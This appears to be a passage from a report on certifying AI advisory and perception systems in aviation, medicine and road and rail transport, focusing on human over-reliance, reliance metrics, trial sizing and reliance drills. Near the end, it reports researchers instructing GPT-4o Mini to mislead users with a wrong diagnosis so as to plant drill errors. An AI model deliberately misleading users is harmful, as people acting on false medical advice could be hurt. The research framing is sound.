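A trust score would probably not reveal the low RSR either. The software is right in 180 of the 200 cases, so the first radiologist has good reason to report high trust. The questionnaire also has no item about the nine correct readings that the radiologist gave up.

Even joint performance may not reveal the problem. The first radiologist would be right 77.5% of the time alone and the software 90%, while the two together would be right 91% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a joint result better than either could achieve alone, so this radiologist meets the definition despite abandoning 60% of the correct readings that the software contradicts. An authority might accept this if the 9% of readings that are wrong delay a routine report, but not if they send patients with a blocked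 artery home.

### Limits of the two ratios

The second ratio is imprecise because it has a small denominator. With 6 successes in 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval for this radiologist's RSR runs from about 0.20 to 0.64. The problem gets worse as the system improves, because there are fewer wrong outputs to test. Schemmer and colleagues avoided it by choosing examples so that half the advice was wrong, although their model was normally right 86% of the time. This makes the estimate more precise but the test less realistic.

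Scoring people by RSR can also penalise sensible behaviour. Without help, participants in the study could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones only about 55% of the time. Many of their correct first answers must have been lucky guesses, and it is reasonable to drop a guess in favour of a usually reliable system. For certification, the applicant should use cases where the operator has real grounds for the right answer, such as an ice report.

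Making people decide before they see the advice also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce over-reliance and that participants may become attached to their first answer. An RSR measured this way is probably too favourable for a cockpit where the ranking appears first. An applicant could instead show one group the advice from the start and compare its results with those of a group that works without it. This keeps the task realistic but loses the record of each person's first decision.

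Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure either. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 10 of the 22 studies used an older approach, which counts every wrong output the person follows as over-reliance. For the radiologist, this gives a rate of 14 in 20, or 70%, because it includes the five cases in which the radiologist and the AI were both wrong from the start. Schemmer's approach, which another 10 studies used, gives 60%. If a regulator set a limit of 65% without naming the measure, the same data could produce either a pass or a fail.

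### Whether explanations help

In the hotel-review experiment, 199 participants saw the model's advice, and about half also saw highlighted words that had influenced it. These explanations helped people accept good advice, raising RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. They did not help people catch bad advice, as RSR barely changed, from 71.9% without explanations to 69.5% with them. Trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

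Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much newer system. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right in 75% of cases. Explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

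They also tested a more detailed display that added the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the car's specifications. With these assessments, people followed correct advice more often but overrode only 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% without them. Participants took agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. A diversion adviser that showed separate green ticks for weather and runway could mislead crews in the same way if both ticks depended on the same outdated report.

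Participants still made more correct decisions overall when they saw explanations and separate assessments with the advice (66.9%) than when they saw only the advice (61.8%). An applicant who reported only this result could present the fuller display as safer, even though participants who saw it overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%). Both groups also did worse than the model would have done alone.

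*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the opposite effect. In an image-classification experiment with 126 participants, explanations shown alongside confidence scores led people to keep more of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, but also to accept less of its correct advice. An authority would want such explanations where accepting wrong advice is much worse than rejecting correct advice, but they seem to have made people more cautious in general. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), by contrast, explanations that included examples led people to accept more of the AI's correct advice (higher RAIR) but keep fewer of their own correct answers when it was wrong (lower RSR).

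These results are consistent if explanations mostly change how willing people are to follow advice, and only sometimes help them tell good advice from bad. Whether explanations make people more or less willing depends on the design and the task, so an applicant cannot infer it from someone else's experiment. Schemmer's and Mishra's participants were also members of the public recruited online. A captain knows far more about runways than those participants knew about hotel reviews, and may be better at spotting a weak reason for the advice.

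### Displayed confidence, training and extra effort

The evidence on displayed confidence is mixed. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites work suggesting that a simple confidence indicator may help people adjust their reliance, while *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures with no effect. A flight crew shown a confidence score of, say, 80% must also decide how to act on it. In objectives EXP-18 and EXP-19, EASA asks for procedures to follow when the system's confidence is low, as well as timely information about unsafe operating conditions. Telling the crew that the AI has little data on icy runways and instructing them to run the landing calculation would probably be more useful than showing a lower score.

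There is little evidence that training reduces over-reliance. In one experiment with 249 people, a tutorial that revealed the AI's mistakes helped those who had overestimated their own ability, but these people had mostly relied on the AI too little. The tutorial may have made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves. Information alone does not seem to be enough, as the Hamburg scenario also suggests. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system made people's confidence in its reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

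Methods that make people think harder have done better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions and "cognitive forcing", such as requiring people to decide before they see the AI's advice, among the measures with positive effects. Citing earlier research, Mishra and colleagues caution that cognitive forcing takes more effort, and that a second opinion that conflicts with the AI's advice can make people rely on the AI less even when it is right.

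### Whether trust belongs in certification

Those who want certification to include trust scores can argue that a system's safety benefit disappears if operators refuse to use it. EASA warns that poor interaction may lead people to switch a system off, and a simulator trial that requires participants to use the system would not reveal this. A questionnaire is also easy to repeat once the system is in service, whereas testers cannot deliberately give pilots dangerous advice on a passenger flight. If trust rises sharply in the first year, the airline could run a new simulator test. The pilots' associations also make calibrated trust a goal of training.

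A system may also be able to use a person's level of trust to decide when to show explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people explanations that support the advice when their trust is low. The hypothesis is that this will reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance, and will work better than always showing such explanations. Designers who use this approach have to estimate trust, whether or not the regulator finds questionnaires useful.

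The opposing view is that a regulator should judge only what operators do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* argues that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A regulator would also have no right score to require, because nobody can say whether a crew should give 4.5 or 6 out of 7 to an adviser that is wrong once in 300 flights. In Schemmer's experiment, people with higher trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so a minimum trust score would favour over-reliance and a maximum would favour under-reliance.

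Measuring behaviour also has weaknesses. A trial covers only the errors the applicant thought to plant, and a poor result does not show its cause. Crews may have accepted Airport A because they trusted the adviser, misread the display or were busy with something else, and each cause needs a different remedy.

On balance, the system should pass or fail on crews' behaviour, with measures of trust used to help explain the result. The NRC's control-room trials already separate pass-or-fail measures from explanatory ones. Asking crews how often they expect the adviser to be wrong, and in what conditions, would be more informative than a general trust score. The applicant could then compare their answers with the adviser's known error rate. If crews expect one error in 1,000 winter rankings and the true figure is one in 50, better training might correct their expectations, and the applicant can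 repeat the trial to see whether it did.

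## Whether machine-learning perception needs its own human-factors evidence

Most experiments with planted errors tested systems that recommend something, such as an airport or a drug dose. A machine-learning detector that marks aircraft in a camera image recommends nothing, and the pilot can still look anywhere. EASA concludes that such a detector needs no human-factors guidance of its own. That conclusion depends on a testable assumption about where pilots look.

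### EASA's treatment of Level 1A

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA estimates how much each level of AI will change the operator's work and what guidance should follow. The two lowest levels get very different answers:

| | Level 1A | Level 1B |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's example in the cockpit | Enhanced detection and display of visual traffic | An assistant that proposes the best diversion |
| Expected effect on the operator's current work | None | Some |
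| Explanations during operation | No change from existing systems | Needed, so that the operator can use the output to decide |
| Human-factors guidance | Existing rules, such as CS 25.1302 | Specific guidance needed |

EASA's other example of Level 1A comes from air traffic control. Before clearing an aircraft to climb, a controller checks whether it will conflict with others at the levels in between, and AI improves the software that helps with this check. In both examples the operator already does the task and may already have a conventional tool for it. EASA reasons that operating the new system is therefore not fundamentally different.

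There is a good case against requiring separate human-factors evidence for machine-learning perception. Pilots have used traffic displays for decades, and they remain responsible for looking out whether a transponder or a neural network produces the symbol. CS 25.1302 applies to both kinds of display. Additional requirements also cost money, and a small manufacturer might respond by not offering a machine-learning detector. PilotEye, a detector from the Swiss company Daedalean, scans for birds, gliders and parachutes as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems, according to AOPA, the US pilots' association. Many of these hazards carry no transponder, so a pilot without the detector can find them only by looking.

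The case against is that people have a reason to look elsewhere when a detector is usually right. IFALPA wants assistance systems to reinforce the pilot's ability to perceive, and warns that over-reliance can lead pilots to neglect their own senses. "Look out for traffic" is still on the pilot's list of tasks, but the pilot may do it less often.

How much that matters depends on two numbers. Let *d* be the share of aircraft that the network finds, and *q* the share of the remaining aircraft that the pilot finds while using the display. If the pilot notices every symbol, the two together find *d* + (1 − *d*) × *q*. Suppose again that a pilot with no display finds 60% of aircraft:

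| Network finds (*d*) | Found together if the pilot stops looking out (*q* = 0) | *q* needed to match a pilot with no display |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |

The first row supports EASA's relaxed approach for the aircraft types the network detects well. For a type it detects only one time in five, the pilot has to spot half of the aircraft it misses to break even. An applicant can measure *d* by running the network on recorded images, but measuring *q* requires pilots.

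An older experiment shows that a display with no authority can affect what pilots notice. Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays*, had airline pilots land in a simulator with flight information projected in front of the windscreen. On one approach another aircraft was blocking the runway, and some pilots using the display did not notice it, although they were facing it. The display had no detection function, so the problem was attention, not over-reliance on a detector. The result is still evidence against the assumption that adding symbols leaves pilots' perception of the outside world unchanged.

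Perception does not seem to need a separate rule, because CS 25.1302 already allows an authority to ask about all this. But an applicant who reads that the operator's work will not change has little reason to list "search for aircraft that the display does not show" as a task. GAMA's method would then miss the over-reliance, as it could with the diversion adviser. A paragraph of guidance that applicants should list that task, and measure *q* where safety depends on it, would solve most of this problem.

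### How applicants and researchers use the label

Level 1A covers a wide range of systems because it is assigned according to what the AI supports, not how much people come to rely on it. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a tool that uses a language model and reports of past incidents to suggest hazard scenarios to safety analysts. Its developers place it in Level 1A because an expert reviews, classifies and accepts every output before it enters any document used for certification.

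Expert review protects well against a bad scenario on the list, but less well against one the tool never suggested. A missing traffic symbol poses the same problem, but leaves less time to think.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies EASA's guidance to a digital twin, or simulated copy, of the UK's en route airspace, in which AI agents plan the movements of aircraft. It repeats EASA's view that designers of Level 1A systems should use existing interface guidelines, but it also adopts several of EASA's objectives on explanation, which EASA considers necessary only from Level 1B. The agents' plans appear as the paper strips on which controllers note their intentions, and human assessors judge whether the explanations are valid. The developers do more than EASA requires at Level 1A, which suggests that testing with people is practical even where EASA sees no special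 need for it.

### Whether EASA has changed its position

EASA's later publications do not clearly withdraw the position. When EASA announced the proposed third issue of the concept paper, it mentioned no change to Level 1A. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, reports that the proposal still separates Level 1A from 1B, and that the depth of human-centred design work varies with the AI level and how critical the application is.

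The same post describes a new idea: EASA would consider lowering the required assurance level by one step, within limits, if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. This makes the question more pressing, because an applicant could not demonstrate a traffic detector's overall benefit from the network's detection rate alone. That benefit is the difference between what pilots find with the display and without it.

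In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA treats Level 1 as a single category and does not say whether perception aids need their own guidance. However, it proposes matching assurance effort to both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system", a principle that fits perception aids better than the table in Issue 2 does. EASA says that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that suits the risk.

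EASA wrote that rule for tools such as HaGen, not for cockpit displays. Applying it to the traffic detector would mean finding out whether pilots independently check the empty parts of the display. If they do, the detector adds to safety and needs little extra evidence. If they have stopped, the detector has become the main means of finding traffic, although its formal level has not changed.

### What aviation projects have tested

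Three aviation projects are often close to this question, and they show how rarely the public evidence includes operators.

| Project | Operators tested | Did anyone make the system fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ADIMA (2024) | None | Yes: the developers gave the networks aged, broken and unfamiliar devices |
| AIRHILT (2025) | None | Partly: the researchers degraded the radio and the visibility |
| Daedalean's traffic and landing systems | Not public | Not public for tests with pilots |

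In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) describe ADIMA, which automatically detects peripherals, meaning devices connected to an aircraft's computers. When the computer starts, it passes a range of currents through each connected device and records the voltages. One neural network, an autoencoder, reconstructs the resulting curve. A large reconstruction error means that the device is unlike those in the training data. If the error is small, a second network classifies the device as a red, green, blue or yellow LED, and the computer assigns it a task in the cabin or emergency lighting.

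The developers tested the networks thoroughly for a small project, training and validating them on 20 LEDs of each colour, measured 20 times each, then trying aged LEDs, broken LEDs, 20 motors and empty sockets. The classifier made no errors on LEDs like those in its training set. It classified 83.3% of the aged LEDs correctly but misclassified every motor and empty socket, mostly with 100% confidence. ADIMA needs both networks because the autoencoder detected the motors and other objects clearly unlike the training LEDs. However, the autoencoder missed a different type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one.

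This clearly demonstrates a confident wrong output, but it doesn't show how people would respond. Luettig and colleagues classify ADIMA as Level 3B because the crew never deals with it, and mark all of EASA's human-factors, explainability and ethics objectives as not applicable. That is reasonable for the flight crew but less convincing for maintenance staff, since ADIMA logs a message when it finds a device in poor condition. The safety assessment includes a case where the system wrongly reports a dead LED as healthy, and rates it Major. Whether a technician would still inspect that lamp is a human-factors question, even though no pilot is involved.

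Perception systems at either end of EASA's scale can avoid dedicated human-factors work, because EASA expects the operator's work to stay the same at Level 1A and there is supposed to be no operator at Level 3B.

*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) presents an open simulator for assistants that warn of conflicts between aircraft. The simulator combines radio calls, camera images and the positions that aircraft broadcast. In one scenario, a pilot cleared to land on runway 01 reads back "runway 19", and the tower fails to correct the error, then clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01.

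The researchers ran each type of runway conflict ten times, with varying visibility and radio noise. On average, the assistant gave its first warning 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Most of that delay came from transcribing speech, which took 5.9 seconds, while the camera software took 0.4 seconds. The cameras typically first detected an aircraft at about 125 metres. An aircraft moving at 70 metres a second covers that distance in less than two seconds, so a warning that depended on the camera alone could come too late.

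No pilots or controllers took part in these runs, although AIRHILT's name includes "human-in-the-loop". Garib and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run controlled studies of workload, awareness and acceptance, but they plan to. They also argue that measures of a component's accuracy, such as the rate of wrongly transcribed words, do not show whether the assistant prevents accidents. The same applies to the time of the first warning, because a warning can prevent an accident only if somebody acts on it. AIRHILT would suit a test of *q* quite well because researchers can swap its detection software. They could suppress one detection and record whether a pilot in the simulator sees the other aircraft anyway.

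Daedalean's detectors are the products nearest to approval. In May 2025, the aviation news outlet AIN (2025) reported that the company had applied to EASA to install its helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, and that EASA and the FAA were willing to treat the process as a test case for certifying machine learning. In June, AIN (2025) reported that the two authorities had completed two of four audits of Ailumina Vista and PilotEye, the aeroplane version, and that Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year. In October, AOPA reported that PilotEye was still going through certification with both authorities.

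Both products are to meet Design Assurance Level C, the third of five levels of rigour. Engineers assign the level according to how severe the effects of a failure would be, and it determines how carefully they develop and verify the software. An applicant can meet it without showing how pilots search the sky.

The public research behind these products also concentrates on the network. CoDANN II, the second joint report by EASA and Daedalean on assurance for neural networks, examines visual traffic detection. Its detailed analysis covers topics such as monitoring the network in flight and recognising inputs unlike its training data. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that, in the project, a network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor mount has a similar triangular shape. A pilot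 can probably dismiss a helicopter symbol on top of a traffic cone, but if the network treats a helicopter as background, no symbol appears for the pilot to assess.

EASA's concept paper also uses a landing guidance system developed with Daedalean as a worked example. For that system, the equivalent test would offset the guidance slightly from the runway and record when pilots notice.

For aviation, the claim that evidence is scarce rests on EASA's publications, academic case studies and press reports about one manufacturer, which is a much narrower basis than a systematic search of the human-factors journals. Luettig and colleagues searched more formally, using Scopus and Google Scholar, and analysed 70 articles on AI in aerospace. But they used general search terms about AI and aerospace engineering and sorted the articles by method and criticality, so their review cannot show how many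 researchers tested operators.

### Medicine: image readers and wrong marks

Medical researchers have run the kind of experiment that aviation seems to lack, in some cases more than twenty years ago. The following studies are well-known examples I did not find through a systematic search, so they show that such evidence exists but not how much.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. They gave 20 professional readers 60 sets of images, 30 of which showed cancer. The software's output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers examined the same images without the software.

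On average, readers with the software found significantly fewer cancers than readers without it. The gap was widest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark properly. This closely resembles the case of the pilot with the traffic display. The software made no decision and the cancer was on the image, but readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was there. The study is limited because the two groups consisted of different people and half the cases contained cancer, whereas fewer than one in a hundred do in screening.

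A more recent experiment tested wrong suggestions instead of missing marks. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
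|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not between reading with and without them, so a hospital cannot judge from the size of the drop whether the software does more harm than good. Choosing a neighbouring category may also be a less serious error than missing a cancer.

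The best evidence on the overall effect is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. In the other group, AI software scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

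Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

Testing the detector alone could not have produced any of these findings. A developer who runs the software on stored images learns how many cancers it marks, which is the medical equivalent of *d*. The trial measured what happened to the women after a radiologist had accepted some marks, rejected others and decided how carefully to search the rest of the image. The count of interval cancers is especially useful because some of them were missed by both the software and the radiologist, and nothing at the time of screening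 reveals those misses.

The trial also tested how work was divided between the software and the radiologists, not just a display. The software's score determined how many people read each woman's images, and a low score meant one reader instead of two. That looks like more than Level 1A on EASA's scale. The result is reassuring because detection improved even though most images had only one reader. But it applies only to this software, these radiologists and this division of work, so a hospital that used the same software differently would need to check again.

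The trial and the planted-error experiments are consistent, because an aid can mislead people on the cases it gets wrong and still help overall, as the calculation for the traffic display shows. A regulator can use the trial to judge the net effect and the experiments to identify which cases need a safeguard.

### What public device summaries show

For software that marks suspicious areas on an image, FDA has long recommended studies in which doctors read the same cases with and without it. Software that only moves urgent scans up the list can usually gain clearance based on its own accuracy and the time it saves. This distinction is similar to EASA's, but the threshold is different, because FDA looks for evidence of how image markers affect readers even though such markers are close to EASA's example of Level 1A.

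FDA publishes short summaries of the devices it clears. In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the summaries of 130 AI devices and found that 126 reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began. They noted that clinicians may use a device differently than its developers intended, and that prospective studies are needed to find out whether they do.

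That count does not show whether the software was tested with users, because a retrospective study can include doctors who read old scans with and without the software, and a prospective study can leave doctors out. There seems to be no widely cited count of how many summaries report human-factors validation. Even a reliable count would measure only what manufacturers report, because a summary can omit a test the manufacturer ran, and FDA's categories let some manufacturers keep their test results in their own files.

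### Roads: drivers who supervise

Road-safety authorities have the most evidence on what happens when people supervise machine perception for months or years. Driver assistance systems have more authority than a Level 1A display because they steer and brake as well as detect, but many of their failures still begin when the system does not recognise something.

In March 2018, a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into a damaged crash barrier while Autopilot was on. The driver did not brake or steer, and he died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2020) concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. It also found that Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention, which measured the force of their hands on the wheel, was ineffective.

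The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. It closed the investigation in April 2024 and reported that in 211 of these crashes, the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. It concluded that Tesla's measures to keep drivers engaged were too weak for what the system allowed. These findings show that over-reliance occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often it occurs or whether the cars crash more often with the system than without it, because NHTSA did not compare the crashes with similar journeys driven by hand.

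An obvious remedy is to monitor the driver's eyes as well. UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, sets requirements for approving driver control assistance systems in Europe and many other countries. The driver remains responsible throughout. The system must monitor the driver's engagement, including where the driver is looking, and give increasingly urgent warnings if the driver disengages. If the driver does not respond, the system must bring the car to a stop. Manufacturers must not mislead customers about what the system can do, and must report on its safety in service.

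This goes well beyond EASA's treatment of Level 1A, because it requires the equipment to manage the operator's attention. But a driver who is watching the road may still not be ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people drive a car with highly reliable automation on a test track. After a long uneventful drive, the car approached an object in its lane and did nothing to avoid it. Attention reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Yet 21 drivers saw the object and still crashed.

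These drivers probably hit the obstacle because they expected the car to deal with it. An eye tracker would have recorded them as attentive until the impact. Regulation 171 sets no minimum share of drivers who must avoid an obstacle the system misses, so a system could meet the regulation's rules on engagement and still produce a result like this one. For the traffic display, the experiment suggests that recording where pilots look is useful, but that the test should also record whether they take avoiding action.

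### Rail: when looking comes too late

Railways are developing cameras and other sensors that detect people, vehicles and debris on the track. *A Review of Vision-Based On-Board Obstacle Detection and Distance Estimation in Railways* (Ristić-Durrant, Franke and Michels, 2021) surveys this work. It covers sensors and algorithms, so it doesn't show how many researchers have tested drivers.

The driver's role differs from the pilot's because a train needs a long distance to stop. At 160 km/h, a train braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 990 metres. At that distance a driver can hardly see a person on the track, even on a straight line in good light. If the detector misses someone, the driver usually cannot correct the miss in time, so a high *q* would contribute little to safety.

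What the driver does after an alarm matters more. Waiting five seconds to confirm it by eye uses up another 220 metres. Drivers who have had many false alarms will be tempted to wait, so for rail it may be more important to test for under-reliance. In slower operations, such as trams and shunting yards, a driver can see far enough to check the system effectively, so a test like the one for pilots makes sense. If a train has no driver on board, the test should cover whoever supervises it remotely.

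### Evidence that is missing and evidence that is private

A lack of published evidence can mean that nobody has run a human-factors test or that only the company and the authority have seen the results. ADIMA clearly had no such test, since its developers considered the human-factors objectives inapplicable. AIRHILT had not had one either as of November 2025, when its researchers described their studies with pilots and controllers as future work.

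Daedalean may have tested pilots extensively with PilotEye and Ailumina Vista, and the FAA and EASA may have examined the results. Companies rarely publish such material, which can contain trade secrets, so competitors, pilots' associations and researchers cannot tell whether an authority asked for it. The same is true of the validation reports that medical-device makers send to the FDA, and of much of the data that carmakers collect from their vehicles.

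The claim that little evidence has been published is therefore fair for machine-learning perception in the cockpit, at least in the sources on certifying it, but wrong for mammography and driver assistance. In those fields, researchers have tested professionals or ordinary drivers with systems that were deliberately made to fail. Their results cannot be used to set *q* for a traffic display, because a radiologist searches a still image and a pilot searches a moving sky between other tasks. But they give an authority enough reason to reject the assumption that a perception aid leaves the operator's work unchanged, and to ask the applicant for a measurement.

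## How much evidence approval needs and how to collect it

An authority that asks an applicant to measure how often operators catch a system's errors must also decide how large the test should be. For equipment failures, safety engineers set stricter limits on how often a failure may happen when its effect would be worse. On a large aeroplane, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers check this by combining the components' failure rates.

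Human error is hard to include in that calculation. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA calls the probabilities of flight-crew error "impossible to predict". A valve's failure rate stays roughly the same from one aeroplane to the next, but a pilot's error rate depends on fatigue, workload, the display and how often the system has been wrong before.

Engineers don't give ordinary software a failure rate, relying instead on a disciplined development process. For learned models, however, EASA wants test results to provide a conservative estimate of how often the model fails in each way when the safety assessment is quantitative. The applicant may then have a failure rate for the model but none for the pilot who is supposed to catch its errors.

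### The arithmetic of a trial

If the diversion adviser ranks an unsuitable airport first in 1 of 1,000 cases and crews miss 10% of those errors, crews accept an unsuitable airport in 1 of 10,000 cases (0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001).

The 10% miss rate has to apply to the errors the adviser makes in service, which may be harder to spot than the errors in a test. If crews miss 2% of obvious errors and 18% of subtle ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives 10%. If nine out of ten errors in service are subtle, crews will miss 16.4% of all errors, and bad outcomes will be 64% more common than the applicant predicted. EASA tells applicants to find the operating conditions in which a model's errors are concentrated. Those conditions would also be a good source of realistic errors for the test.

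Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. If operators miss a share *p* of errors, the probability that they catch all of *n* independent errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, approximately 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a miss, the applicant can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. If operators miss one error, the applicant needs about 475 trials to support the same limit.

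Trials are rarely independent, because some people are more careful than others. Twenty trials by one pilot therefore provide less information than one trial by each of 20 pilots. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the total number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. If 15 pilots each do 20 trials and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 103 independent ones and the upper limit is near 3%.

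More trials per person would help only a little. With a correlation of 0.1 between trials by the same person, 15 people can never provide the equivalent of more than 150 independent trials (15 ÷ 0.1), so the applicant needs more people. This calculation is approximate. If nobody misses an error, the applicant cannot estimate the correlation from the results and has to assume a value or take one from earlier studies.

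An authority could work backwards from the rate of bad outcomes it is willing to accept. The table assumes an adviser that is wrong in 1 of 1,000 cases and a trial in which nobody misses an error:

| Acceptable rate of bad outcomes | Highest acceptable miss rate | Independent trials needed | People needed, at 20 trials each and a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | About 30 | 5 |
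| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | About 300 | 44 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | 435 |

Five pilots would be too few to represent an airline's crews, even if the formula allows it. The trials in the second row are feasible but expensive, because 44 people each doing 20 trials of 20 minutes would need more than 290 hours in the simulator. Most applicants could not run the trials in the third row, so an authority should not accept a safety case that depends on operators missing only one error in 1,000. Testing the network is much cheaper, because a computer can run 3,000 recorded cases without a pilot.

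A good design can also fail such a test by bad luck. If crews really miss 0.5% of errors, half the limit in the second row, they have only a 22% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a miss. The authority could allow a few misses in a larger test if it sets the number beforehand.

The 15 participants per user group in a medical validation test are enough to find common design faults, which the manufacturer can then correct, but too few to show that an error is rare. If a use error affects 10% of users, the probability that at least one of the 15 makes it is 79% (1 − 0.9¹⁵). For an error that affects 1% of users, the probability is only 14%. If none of the 15 makes a particular error, it could still affect up to 18% of users, at 95% confidence.

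### Four ways to gather evidence

| Method | What it can detect | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with planted faults | Whether operators catch chosen errors, including dangerous ones, and why they miss them | High for each trial | False reassurance, because participants expect faults |
| Reliance drills at work | Whether operators have stopped checking after long use | Low for each trial once the system is set up | Harm from a planted error, and resentment among staff |
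| Staged introduction | Problems that nobody thought to test | Delayed benefits and extra supervision | Harm to the first users and the public |
| In-service monitoring | Trends and rare events across a whole fleet | Recording equipment and analysts | Late discovery, and misses that leave no trace |

Simulation is the only one of the four that can safely test dangerous errors before approval. The experimenter knows the right answer, can repeat the same situation with many crews and can interview those who miss the error. The main difficulty, as with the stroke software, is that errors have to be far more common in the simulator than in service. Even if 1 in 100 recommendations were wrong, each pilot would need to see 2,000 of them to encounter 20 errors.

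Drills during normal work avoid much of this problem. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations deliberately introduce mistakes into an AI system's output and see whether users reject them. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send their staff. Airport security uses a similar method. X-ray machines add images of fictional weapons to scans of passengers' bags, then notify the screener that the image was a test.

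In one of their hypothetical examples, doctors use an AI assistant to draft emails to patients. A drill would go roughly like this:

1. The investigators choose a mistake that is small but could affect a patient's health, and that a doctor working alone would not make.
2. They assess the risk. The email system blocks sending during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent answer.
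3. The assistant puts such a mistake into about one email in 1,000. A doctor who tries to send it fails the drill.
4. The investigators check whether the drill caused any harm and explain its purpose to the doctor.
5. A doctor who fails gets a warning, then a training course if the problem continues. If many doctors fail, the hospital changes the procedure or stops using the assistant.

A large organisation could collect a lot of evidence this way. If 100 doctors each send 40 such emails a day, each will encounter about nine drills in a year of 225 working days, or about 900 between them. At the correlation used above, that is equivalent to about 500 independent trials. The doctors would also encounter the mistakes at a realistic rate, in the middle of ordinary work.

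Hunter and colleagues suggest that a language model could produce the mistakes itself. When they instructed GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user, it gave a wrong diagnosis for a heart sound that it normally identified correctly. This would save labour, but some mistakes would be much harder to spot than others, so an expert should grade how hard each one is to spot before anyone interprets the failure rate.

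Drills can also make staff anxious, or lead them to reject good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. Hunter and colleagues accept that in some settings, such as nuclear command and control, drills are safe only in a dedicated training environment. The same should apply to an AI that advises pilots on diverting a passenger flight. Pilots' associations would probably object to the individual warnings, since they accept monitoring only if nobody uses it for punishment. An airline could report results for the whole group instead.

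There is no direct evidence yet that these drills reduce over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues outline a randomised trial but do not report having run it. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions in an hour without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. Even a positive result would not show whether the drills still work after a year.

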